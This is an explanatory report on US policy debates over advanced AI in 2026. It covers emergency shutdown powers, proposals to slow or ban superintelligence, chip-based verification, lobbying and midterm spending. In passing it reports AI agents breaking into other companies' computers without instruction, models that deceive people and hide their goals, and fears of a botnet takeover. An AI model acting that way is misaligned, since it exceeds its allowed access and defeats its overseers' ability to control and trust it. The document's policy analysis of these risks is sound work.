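Liability is least effective at deterring the largest disasters. If a release has a 1% chance of causing $1 trillion in damage, the expected harm is $10 billion. But a developer with $100 billion in assets can't pay more than that, so its expected loss is at most $1 billion, and it may take a risk that is bad for everyone else. Insurance requirements could narrow the gap between the developer's expected loss and the expected harm for ordinary accidents. No payment could compensate for human extinction, so people who fear it want there to be a power to block a model before it can do harm.

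### Delay and the abuse of emergency powers

A licensing system could keep a useful medical or security tool off the market for months. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) describes a common argument that governments should instead regulate how people use AI, so that developers remain free to experiment. But it notes that rules on use can be just as burdensome, and often more so. Such rules can affect every hospital and bank, rather than a few rich developers. They also come too late if a model breaks into other systems before its release.

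Emergency power could do more damage if misused. A president might threaten to shut down a company that criticised him, or favour one whose owner supported him. Under the Kill Switch Act, the Secretary would have to consult two other officials but would not need their agreement. A company that received an order could ask the Secretary to reconsider within 48 hours, but it would have to obey in the meantime, and the request would fail automatically if the Secretary did not answer within five days. The company could also challenge the order in a federal appeals court. The Act's text sets no expiry date for the order.

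These protections are too weak for such a large power, but they can be improved. For example, an order could lapse after two weeks unless a judge extended it. Even without the proposal, the government would still have emergency powers, since the June directive stopped two models with no procedure designed for the purpose.

To limit abuse, Anthropic's draft would let the government block a model only if the model posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's control. Hashim (2026) objects in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* that this would arguably make it legally harder to stop a dangerous model than it is now.

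The word "imminent" is the main difficulty. It fits a model about to help someone release a pathogen, but a model that hides its goals may show no sign of an approaching disaster. Congress could allow a short suspension on credible evidence that a developer can't control its model, and require proof of a more serious danger before officials block the model for months.

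## What is the case for slowing or banning the most advanced AI?

The case for slowing AI development is that companies can't yet ensure control of their most capable models, but are already using them to build stronger ones. A company that slows down alone may be overtaken by a rival, so supporters want a rule that binds everyone. The evidence for these points is fairly good, but claims about how soon the danger will arrive and how much a delay would help are forecasts. Proposals range from preparing to slow down later to banning superintelligence permanently. Their supporters disagree mainly about how much time safety work needs.

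### The argument, step by step

The July break-ins are direct evidence that developers don't reliably control their models. Anthropic's Dario Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, accepted that the attack on Hugging Face did little damage, but argued that a group of agents with similar faults and greater abilities could have caused a catastrophe. He worried that within 6 to 12 months, or by September 2027 at the latest, such a group could take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

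The next step in the argument is that companies won't slow down enough by themselves. According to *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from Sen. Bernie Sanders's office, Meta and OpenAI said in 2025 that they would halt development if they could no longer operate their technology safely, and Anthropic made a similar commitment in 2023. Sanders's office complained that none of them had taken meaningful steps to act on these commitments. That was a little harsh, because OpenAI had briefly paused its training after the July attack, as Axios reported.

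Suppose two companies would both prefer a slow race to a fast one. Each still gains by racing if the other slows down, and falls behind if it slows down while the other races, so both race. This is a prisoner's dilemma. The situation is more hopeful if both believe a fast race will probably kill everyone, because then neither gains by cheating. Each would slow down if it could check that the other was doing the same.

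Anthropic has supplied some evidence of this pressure. In November Amodei recommended that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one, but his own company adopted a wait of only 14 days, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026). But Anthropic also delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, so a leading company can slow down a little on its own.

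AI's growing role in AI research makes the problem more urgent. In November, the evaluation group METR found that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI's help, The Straits Times reported. Amodei doesn't think AI can yet build its successors without people. In September, more than 20 researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, warned that automating AI research could set off an "intelligence explosion" (Gioino, 2026, *Newly reelected Sen. John Hickenlooper sketches Democrats' AI line*).

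Whether that happens depends on how quickly research gets harder. Suppose one generation of models takes 12 months to build, and each generation doubles the speed of research on the next. The following generations take 6, 3 and 1.5 months, and a developer could get through any number of them within two years. But if each advance is also twice as hard to find as the last, the two effects cancel and every generation still takes 12 months. METR's finding is consistent with either case.

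The last step in the argument is that extra time would make AI safer. Amodei thinks a pause made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to show the behaviour that safety researchers needed to study. Now that models can deceive people and carry out cyberattacks, he believes an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger. Daniel Kokotajlo's AI Futures Project thinks this is far too optimistic and that safety work needs many years (Lifland 2026, *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*). Both estimates are judgements, because nobody knows how to make superintelligence safe or how long it would take to find out.

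### From preparing to slow down to stopping

The July employees' letter, "Pacing the Frontier", called for an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" for slowing down (quoted by Mowshowitz in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*). The letter would not slow anything by itself. OpenAI endorsed this work and said the world would at some point need to control the pace of AI, but a company can agree to that without changing anything it does today. On 4 September the lead lawmakers behind three state AI safety laws went further, urging the companies to start coordinating at once, in a letter published by the New York State Assembly (2026).

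In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) proposes a law with five elements. Three of them concern risk assessments, testing and evaluators inside companies. A fourth is the waiting period, which a government agency could lengthen. During the wait, a company could sell the new model or test it, but could not use it to improve future frontier models. Researchers would keep working with the previous model, so progress would continue more slowly.

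Lifland and his colleagues modelled the effects, assuming that the 60-to-90-day wait began in January 2027 and covered every improvement to a model. They estimated that this wait would delay fully automated AI research by about two months, and AI that can do nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. Anthropic's 14-day wait would delay the same milestones by about two weeks and four weeks, respectively. The six-week training delay would add only two or three days, because the company's other research would continue. These are median results with wide uncertainty. The real effect could be smaller, because Amodei's rule would cover only models with "significantly greater capabilities" and a company could introduce improvements in small steps.

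Even a short delay can be useful, though. Amodei says Anthropic used its delay to move staff to security work, and that it found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. That count doesn't show how many were serious.

In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November, the company's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman propose limits on how capable AI becomes relative to people, as a starting point for shared standards. Companies would have to show that their safeguards work before crossing each limit, and the limits could loosen as safety techniques and human abilities improve. Altman and Brockman also give a reason for limits even if alignment research succeeds: a perfectly aligned AI "may also be beyond our control" if people can't understand it (quoted in Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans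 in Control*).

A limit on the most advanced AI requires a way to measure how capable a model is. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggests perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text after pretraining, the first stage of training. If a model typically gives the correct next word a one-in-eight chance, its perplexity is 8. Better models have lower perplexity. But companies then train models to solve problems and follow instructions, and perplexity doesn't capture those gains. Kaplan (2026), writing for Anthropic in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, says a perplexity limit would push companies to do more of this second-stage training. He also thinks the measure is easy to game.

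Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, estimated how fast AI would still improve under such a limit. Among reasoning models that anyone can download, those with the same perplexity improved about 52% as fast as the best models did overall. At that rate, a year's progress would take about 23 months, with a plausible range of 16 to 34. Ivanov doubts the result applies to the leading companies' models. Those companies might also progress faster than this if a limit led them to put all their effort into the second stage.

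Senator John Hickenlooper has suggested considering a ban on recursive self-improvement. He told Fortune in November that "maybe we don't need recursive learning, unlimited", but also that he wanted American AI to be the best in the world, according to Gioino. A ban would need to define recursive self-improvement carefully. Companies have used AI for years to filter training data and speed up calculations, so a ban on every use of AI in AI research would outlaw routine work. If the law banned only self-improvement without human involvement, a company could comply by having an employee approve changes that nobody understood.

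Lifland wants a pause in AI research as soon as possible, to gain time and show China that the United States is serious. The government would then try to negotiate an international slowdown, similar to the AI Futures Project's Plan A. If China refused and seemed determined to race, American companies would resume research as slowly as they could without falling behind, while the government tried to slow China down.

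| Proposal | What it would restrict | When | Who must agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employees' letter | Nothing yet | If a slowdown becomes necessary | US government, then other countries |
| Amodei's waiting period | Use of a much stronger model to improve later ones | First 60–90 days | Congress |
| Altman and Brockman's limits | How capable AI becomes relative to people | Until safeguards are adequate | Leading developers |
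| Hickenlooper's idea | Recursive self-improvement | Not specified | Congress |
| AI Futures Project's plan | AI research, then the pace of development | Now, then under an agreement | United States and China |
| Sanders–Casar bill | Advanced AI, and all superintelligence | Until new rules exist, and permanently | Congress, with agreements abroad to follow |
| ControlAI's ban | Superintelligence | Before anyone builds it | All countries |

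### A close look at the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar released their bill on 23 September, during Chinese president Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington. Their summary defines superintelligence in two ways. The first is a system that can "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. The second is a system that can plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, including by undermining the US government.

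The first definition is much broader than the usual one, because AI would not have to outperform the best humans. A model that equals an ordinary person at many kinds of mental work might qualify, and some models already on sale arguably do. *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026) describes the test as exceeding human ability, which is narrower. The wording matters because the bill's new agency would supervise the destruction of any superintelligence. The second definition is closer to the danger people fear, but testers could not safely let a model try to overthrow a government to see whether it could.

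The bill would also ban systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics", according to Roll Call's *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). These include a system's ability to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, deceive people or modify its own functions. As Kokotajlo told the Senate, current models sometimes hide that they are pursuing a goal nobody gave them. A strict reading of the bill could therefore ban existing products. Congress could avoid this by specifying how much deception or help with a weapon would trigger the ban.

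Supporters can reply that laws often use an imprecise term and leave a regulator to define it. That is reasonable for the permanent ban if the new agency writes clear tests, but less so for the pause, which would start before the agency had written any. Casar said the pause would not cover all AI systems, but the sponsors' summary doesn't give a threshold of computing power or spending for "advanced AI". The sponsors could borrow the threshold of 10²⁶ training calculations used in both the FRONTIER Act and the Hawley–Blumenthal bill.

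The summary gives no end date for the pause, so a dispute over the new department's budget or leadership could prolong it by years. After the pause, developers would have to submit plans before building an advanced model and get approval before releasing it to the public. For recursive self-improvement, the plans matter more than the release approval, because a company could use a dangerous model in its own research without releasing it.

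People who broke or tried to get around these rules could go to prison for up to 20 years. Companies would face the "corporate death penalty", a term that usually means forced dissolution. The sponsors compare the prison terms to those for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Such penalties make sense for someone who deliberately builds a banned system, but the law should protect researchers who report an unexpected result and stop, because they can't always predict a model's abilities before training it.

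The bill would make it US policy to seek a worldwide ban through international agreements, cooperation with allies and export controls. The domestic ban would not depend on any of these. Some critics, including people in the technology industry, told Casar that the United States should not pause without an agreement. He replied that no other industry relies on voluntary commitments based on companies' own tolerance for risk. That is a good argument for regulation, but it doesn't address whether the United States should pause before other countries agree to.

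Several AI company employees endorsed the bill, including a safety researcher at OpenAI and a Google DeepMind engineer who thought the current path would most likely end in catastrophe. But the Alliance for Secure AI, which also wants Congress to act on superintelligence, preferred "a more measured approach". The bill's ban is permanent, whereas the Future of Life Institute's statement would let a ban end once scientists broadly agreed that superintelligence was safe and the public strongly supported building it. Those conditions could make a ban easier to defend to people who hope for great benefits from AI later.

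### How could anyone check?

Training a frontier model takes so many chips that it is hard to hide. Suppose a chip can do 10¹⁵ calculations a second and averages 40% of that speed. A training run of 10²⁶ calculations would then take about 29,000 chips running for 100 days. The chips and their cooling might draw 40 megawatts, about as much electricity as 30,000 American homes use.

A government could therefore require companies to report large training runs, and compare the reports with sales of chips and electricity. Only a few companies make the most advanced chips, so officials could also keep a register of who owns them. They could check that a chip had not moved by having a trusted computer send it a signal and time the reply. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so if the round trip takes 5 milliseconds or less, the chip can't be more than about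 500 kilometres away.

A chip's location doesn't show what the chip is doing, so inspectors also have to go inside the data centre. They could count the chips and compare records of their use with what the company had declared. Amodei wants evaluators to work permanently inside AI companies, and calls this the key to verifying any slowdown. These evaluators could check whether staff had used a new model for research during its waiting period. China would have to accept something similar for an international agreement to work.

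Chip export controls limit the computing power available to Chinese developers, which may give American companies more time to slow down without losing their lead. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Amodei supports three bills on these controls. The Chip Security Act would require ways to check where exported chips are, the AI Overwatch Act would let Congress review sales to rival countries, and the MATCH Act would press allies to adopt American limits on chipmaking equipment. The controls could also give the United States something to offer in a negotiation. But they encourage China to make its own chips, which an American register would not include.

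A rule based on computing power would become weaker over time. If the computing needed for the same result fell by two-thirds each year, the 29,000 chips would fall to about 3,200 after two years. A METR employee quoted by Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, says much of the recent acceleration seems to come from using computing power more efficiently. Limits on AI research are even harder to check, because many experiments are far smaller than a full training run and look like ordinary work.

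Inspectors would not need to catch every violation immediately to verify an agreement, although critics conclude that countries could not verify one. If inspectors had a 40% chance of finding a secret project each year, they would have a 78% chance of finding it within three years. But if AI could complete the project's research in six months, the chance would be less than a quarter. Countries therefore have a reason to set up inspections before research is fully automated, as the signatories of the employees' letter wanted. A congressional committee could help by asking the Commerce Department how many advanced chips it can locate now.

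### Would China simply continue?

President Trump told the United Nations in September that "whoever wins superintelligence wins", and that the United States was far ahead of China. He rejected what he called a "globalist scheme to control" AI. If he is right about superintelligence, a country that stops while others continue gives up its chance to win.

This objection becomes more serious the longer the delay. China's best downloadable model is only about three months behind. By Lifland's estimate, Amodei's waiting period would delay automated research by about two months, so the United States could probably keep its lead, though only just. A pause of several years, many times longer than that lead, would erase it. Lifland agrees, and argues that this makes an international agreement necessary. Amodei rejects a pause as "infeasible and undesirable", partly because he doesn't want authoritarian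 states to build powerful AI first.

Supporters of a ban reply that nobody wins if the first superintelligence escapes its developer's control, and that Chinese leaders have as much to lose as American ones. This gives China a reason to agree only if its leaders believe it. There are some signs that talks are possible. Amodei notes that the White House arranged a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, and Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House China committee, has called for an agreement on "basic inspections and safety standards". However, letting foreign inspectors into data centres would be a much bigger step than setting up a hotline.

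If the United States paused before negotiating, as Lifland proposes, China could draw out the talks while American companies waited. Congress could reduce that risk by setting an end date for the pause and extending it only if China also paused.

### The cost of waiting

Amodei thinks AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. His father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later, so he knows the harm a delay can do. Suppose more advanced AI would prevent 10 million deaths a year. A two-year delay would then lead to 20 million deaths. Human extinction would kill more than 8 billion people, so the delay would save more lives than it lost, on average, if it reduced the chance of extinction by more than about 0.25 percentage points.

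The required improvement would seem small to someone who accepts Evan Hubinger's estimate of a more than 10% chance within a decade, but not to someone who thinks the risk is close to zero. The calculation also depends on companies using the time well. If they made no progress on safety, a two-year delay would still result in the same 20 million deaths. Hospitals and researchers could keep using existing models during a pause, though, so they would keep some of the benefits.

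### Who would set the pace?

Limits on AI could protect the companies that are already ahead. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic was winning the race when Amodei proposed to slow it. Karpf agrees that commercial competition is dangerous, but doesn't think the industry should regulate itself.

The effect on competition depends on the rule. A limit on capability could reduce the leading companies' advantage by holding them back while smaller companies caught up. A costly approval process would increase that advantage if only the richest companies could afford it. A private agreement between companies could be worse than either, because the companies could choose terms that suited them and might break competition law. Amodei acknowledges that some kinds of coordination are legally difficult and need government support. If Congress set the limits, it could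 first hear from smaller companies and independent researchers, and it could apply the same rule to Anthropic as to everyone else.

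## What do opponents argue, and how strong is their position?

Opponents of the campaign argue that its supporters exaggerate the danger, that companies and existing law can deal with it, and that new rules would mainly help the biggest developers. Their best arguments are about the quality of the evidence and who would gain from regulation. The industry's main political network did badly in close races in November 2026, but President Trump can still veto a bill, and Republican senators can block one.

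### Is the danger exaggerated?

Trump called the warnings a "hoax" and a "sick conspiracy" in September, after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic. House Speaker Mike Johnson said more mildly that the industry's fears of AI wiping out humanity were overstated, according to Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026).

Both could have made a stronger case for doubt by pointing out that the July break-ins did little damage and that Evan Hubinger's estimate of the chance of extinction is a personal judgement. *What Trump has said about AI kill switch as Democrats take Congress* (Giella, 2026) reports that Microsoft co-founder Bill Gates used a similar argument against kill switch laws, saying that AI systems could not yet take over computers by themselves and resist being shut down. OpenAI was able to deactivate its model in July, but its models had broken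 into other companies' computers without anyone telling them to. Gates also wants mandatory monitoring, which would probably need a new law.

Calling AI risk a "hoax" is hard to defend when the government's June directive took two Anthropic models offline over what Ted Lieu says were fears of cyberattacks. Someone who believes in that danger can still doubt that AI will cause extinction, but they have a reason to want some safeguards.

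Some members of Congress think the warnings hurt the people who make them. The anonymous senior Democrat who disagreed with Coxon told Solender that people who bring "extreme predictions like that" usually damage their own credibility. This objection has force because congressional staff can't check a forecast that AI will kill everyone by 2030, and if nothing happens by then, the next warning will be easier to ignore. But Coxon's posts led dozens of members to call for action within days, which years of more cautious warnings had not done. A constituent who doesn't know how an office will react can start with the July break-ins, which the companies themselves disclosed.

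### Can companies and existing law handle it?

"They can self-police, they can self-regulate," Johnson said of AI companies on 15 September. He had no objection to companies slowing down by choice, but he opposed a moratorium because he thought the United States would lose its edge over China. These positions are hard to reconcile, because a voluntary slowdown by every leading American company would let China catch up as quickly as one ordered by Congress. Johnson could reply that companies would speed up again once China got close, while Congress might take years to repeal a law.

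Thom Tillis, a retiring Republican senator from North Carolina, suggested a more workable version. Companies would first agree on how to regulate themselves and punish violations, and Congress could then write some of those rules into law. That would use the companies' expertise, but it would also let them choose the starting point for legislation. At the House roundtable in April, the law professor Spencer Overton told members that constituents expected their elected officials, not companies, to protect them, according to Rep. Dave Min's office.

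Trump also argues that the government needs no new powers. "We already have tremendous CRIMINAL and REGULATORY power over these companies!" he wrote on 14 September. The June directive shows that he is partly right. But an emergency order doesn't make companies test their models or report failures, so officials may not learn that they need to issue one. Josh Hawley, a Republican, approves of the informal testing the administration already does and wants a law so that it will continue.

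The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, is less opposed to legislation than Trump is. *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach* (Londono, 2026) argues for light regulation that deals with the main concerns without holding back innovation. Londono thinks the threat of a veto could push Congress towards such a bill. His disagreement with many campaigners is about how much to regulate.

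### Do warnings of extinction distract from present harms?

Some people who want stricter rules for AI object to the emphasis on extinction, as Leach did after studying the Senate's hearings. They argue that people are already suffering from scams and discrimination, and that hearings on superintelligence take up committee time that could be spent on those problems.

So far, though, Congress has spent more time on present harms than on loss of control. Some safeguards would help with both. For example, an evaluator with access to a company's records could look for models that help scammers as well as models that escape from tests.

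### Who would gain from new rules?

Axios reported in December that David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, had called Dario Amodei's November plan for pacing AI "regulatory capture". The term means that an industry has bent regulation to its own advantage, for instance through audits that start-ups can't afford. *The AI Factions* (Gage, 2026), a guide to the groups in AI politics, finds the same belief among the technology investors who favour light regulation.

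OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, is a major donor to the largest political network for light regulation. This is evidence against the claim that strict rules simply protect the leading companies, because if they did, OpenAI's executives should want them as much as Anthropic's do. OpenAI itself has supported some legislation. In September it was the strongest supporter of the Senate Commerce Committee's talks on a bill, according to *AI risk warnings belie lack of consensus in Congress* (Gold and Wu, 2026). Anthropic, Democrats and safety groups worried that those talks would let the industry regulate itself.

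Sacks's warning applies to weak laws too, because a large company might gain as much from a loose federal law that overrides stricter state rules as from a strict one that burdens its rivals. The warning is a good reason to check who drafted a bill, but it doesn't show that Congress should pass nothing.

### What AI companies spend on lobbying

OpenAI nearly doubled its federal lobbying spending to $2.22 million in the first half of 2026, and Anthropic nearly tripled its own to $3.53 million. The Financial Times reported these figures from public filings, and digi.no summarised them in *KI-gigantene pøser ut penger på lobbyvirksomhet*. Anthropic alone outspent Nvidia in the second quarter (Stan, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic now out-lobby Nvidia in Washington*).

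Older technology companies still spend more on lobbying than AI companies do. Google spent about $6.5 million and Microsoft about $5 million in the first half of the year. Gold (2026) reports in *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* that Meta spent $5.9 million in the third quarter alone. Eleven technology, social media and AI companies and their trade associations spent a combined $20 million from January to March, according to Issue One's *Reeling From Major Lawsuit Losses, Big Tech Injects Huge Sums* (2026). AI companies' spending jumped again in the third quarter, as they faced criticism from both parties and the prospect of more regulation, according to POGO's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026).

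Not all of this money is spent opposing safeguards, since the companies also lobby about data centres and many other subjects, and Anthropic wants some rules that its competitors don't. The totals are better evidence of access than of opposition. Anthropic spent nearly $600,000 a month on lobbying in the first half of the year, while ControlAI had the equivalent of 1.2 full-time staff meeting members of Congress and their aides.

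### Money in the midterms

Supporters of stronger safeguards spent more on the 2026 elections than supporters of light regulation. Most of the money went through super PACs, political committees that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but can't give money to candidates. By Gage's count on 6 November, AI-focused super PACs had spent $72.3 million, with $44.4 million from committees that favour safeguards and $27.9 million from their opponents. Another tracker put the total at $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats (Stan, 2026, *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*).

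| Network | What it wants | Main donors | General election results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | Light regulation and one national law that overrides state laws | Investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz; Greg and Anna Brockman | Lost competitive races in South Carolina, Montana and North Carolina; won mostly in safe seats |
| Public First | Binding rules for frontier developers | Anthropic, Amodei and Anthropic researchers | Its Democrats won; its Republicans mostly lost |
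| Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together | To make AI industry money a liability for candidates | AI workers, teachers' unions and Democratic donors | Every candidate they opposed lost |

The most expensive fight was a Democratic primary in New York City in June. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Alex Bores, a state legislator who co-wrote New York's RAISE Act, and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. Bores lost to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety. The industry's side could claim to have punished a critic, but the winner didn't oppose regulation.

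After that race, the industry's side became more cautious. In *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, Sledge (2026) found in late October that only 5% of direct spending by AI super PACs had gone to contested general election races. Campaign finance experts told him that the committees had noticed how unpopular AI had become. Sam Altman said the same month that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

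A candidate's party seems to have mattered more than which AI network paid for the advertisements, so the results are weaker evidence about AI than either side might like. Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together appear to have won all 11 of their attempts, but both opposed Jon Husted of Ohio, so they defeated ten people. Nine of the ten were Republicans, in a year when Democrats gained more than 40 House seats. In Florida's 25th district, the Democrat, Jared Moskowitz, won with backing from Leading the Future, while Public First backed his Republican opponent.

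Spending on candidates is also only part of the money. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) counts more than $180 million in gifts, including money on both sides, from AI developers, executives and investors to super PACs and groups that don't disclose their donors. Leading the Future still had just over $20 million after the election and plans to spend on the 2028 campaign.

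The safety side is also vulnerable because it relies heavily on one AI company. Anthropic gave $40 million to Public First's nonprofit arm, according to Gage. Sledge reports that Anthropic barred the nonprofit from spending that money on elections, though Amodei separately gave the network $1 million. The $40 million is five times the maximum the Future of Life Institute planned to spend on its own campaign. Opponents can point out that a developer is paying for the campaign to regulate its rivals, even if Public First's views are sincere. Groups that take no money from AI companies can answer that charge more easily.

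### Popular, but how important?

Many voters say they want safeguards, but they may not choose a candidate for that reason. Brendan Steinhauser, who leads the Alliance for Secure AI, told Newsweek that his group's polling just before the election found that 81% of voters wanted candidates who support AI safety. He didn't give the question's wording or the number of people polled. Almost nobody opposes safety in general, so the figure would be more useful if the question mentioned a trade-off, such as slower medical research or a smaller lead over China.

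The NBC exit poll came closer to measuring priority. In it, 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor, but they could name several major factors. *US Midterms Favor Candidates Backing AI Regulation* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that more voters cited government corruption, the cost of living and the war with Iran. Hiscott and Hendrycks work for the Center for AI Safety and would have had reason to celebrate the result, yet they call AI's effect on the congressional elections unclear.

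The two polls can both be right because agreeing with a policy takes much less conviction than changing a vote over it. Suppose 81 of every 100 voters want AI safety laws, but only four would switch parties to get them. A representative who won by 20 points could lose all four and still win comfortably, but one who won by two points could lose the seat.

Local issues also affect voters more directly. Chow (2026) reports in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* that opposition to data centres helped shape key races. Residents can see a data centre and may blame it for their electricity bills, but they don't see a model almost escape from a test. New members of Congress may therefore believe voters elected them to deal with data centres, so constituents who care about losing control of AI need to say so explicitly.

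### What can still stop a bill

Most bills need 60 of the Senate's 100 votes, because a minority can otherwise block a final vote by filibuster, which keeps debate open. Democrats had 47 seats before the election, counting independents who vote with them, and gained at least seven. Friedman (2026), in *What the shockingly large Democratic election sweep means for the tech world*, also cites an NBC projection of at least 258 House seats. The table shows how many Republican votes Democrats would need with 54 senators and 258 representatives, if every Democrat supported the bill and every member voted.

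| Step | Votes needed | Republicans needed |
|---|---|---|
| Pass the House | 218 | 0 |
| End a Senate filibuster | 60 | 6 |
| Override a veto in the House | 290 | 32 |
| Override a veto in the Senate | 67 | 13 |

The filibuster is the easier obstacle. Hawley and John Kennedy of Louisiana have each sponsored an AI safety bill, and John Thune and Ted Cruz have been negotiating one with the Democrat Amy Klobuchar. If all four Republicans supported the same bill, Democrats would need only two more Republican votes. But these senators want different things, and a bill with a Republican sponsor can still fail. In September the Senate blocked Kennedy's AI Emergency Button Act, which would have required developers to let people shut their systems down in an emergency.

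From January, Thune will be in the minority and no longer able to schedule a vote as majority leader, but he could help find the Republicans that Democrats need. In September he called his draft with Klobuchar the "right approach" but wasn't sure it would advance. John Barrasso, his deputy, didn't expect a vote.

A veto would be much harder to overcome, because 13 Republican senators would have to vote against Trump on a bill he had rejected. Before the election he promised to become "Mr. Veto" if Republicans lost their majority, and to refuse any legislation led by Democrats. He might make an exception for AI, where members of both parties have sponsored bills. Democrats could also put safeguards in the annual defence bill, which presidents are usually reluctant to veto. Republican senators have defied the White House on AI before, when they helped remove the ban on state AI laws by 99–1,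 but that vote only deleted a provision.

Each party is also divided internally. Among Republicans, Anna Paulina Luna demanded a special session on AI, but Johnson told CNN that rushing to regulate in an emergency session would lose the race to China. Democratic leaders agree that Congress should do something. Chuck Schumer said in September that Congress must act if Trump doesn't, and asked for a classified briefing on frontier AI for all senators. Hakeem Jeffries promised to make AI a priority. But eNCA's *Alarm over AI grows as divided US Congress struggles to act* (2026) describes a split between Bernie Sanders, who wants a ban on superintelligence, and Democrats who prefer safety reviews or mandatory reporting.

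Neither the filibuster nor a veto can stop a committee from holding a hearing or issuing a subpoena, and from January Democrats will be able to do both without Republican votes. The obstacles to a hearing will be disagreements among Democrats, competition between committees and the other investigations the party has promised. Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) suggests that Democrats want to look beyond chip sales, but committee chairs will still decide how much time to spend on the risk of losing control of AI.
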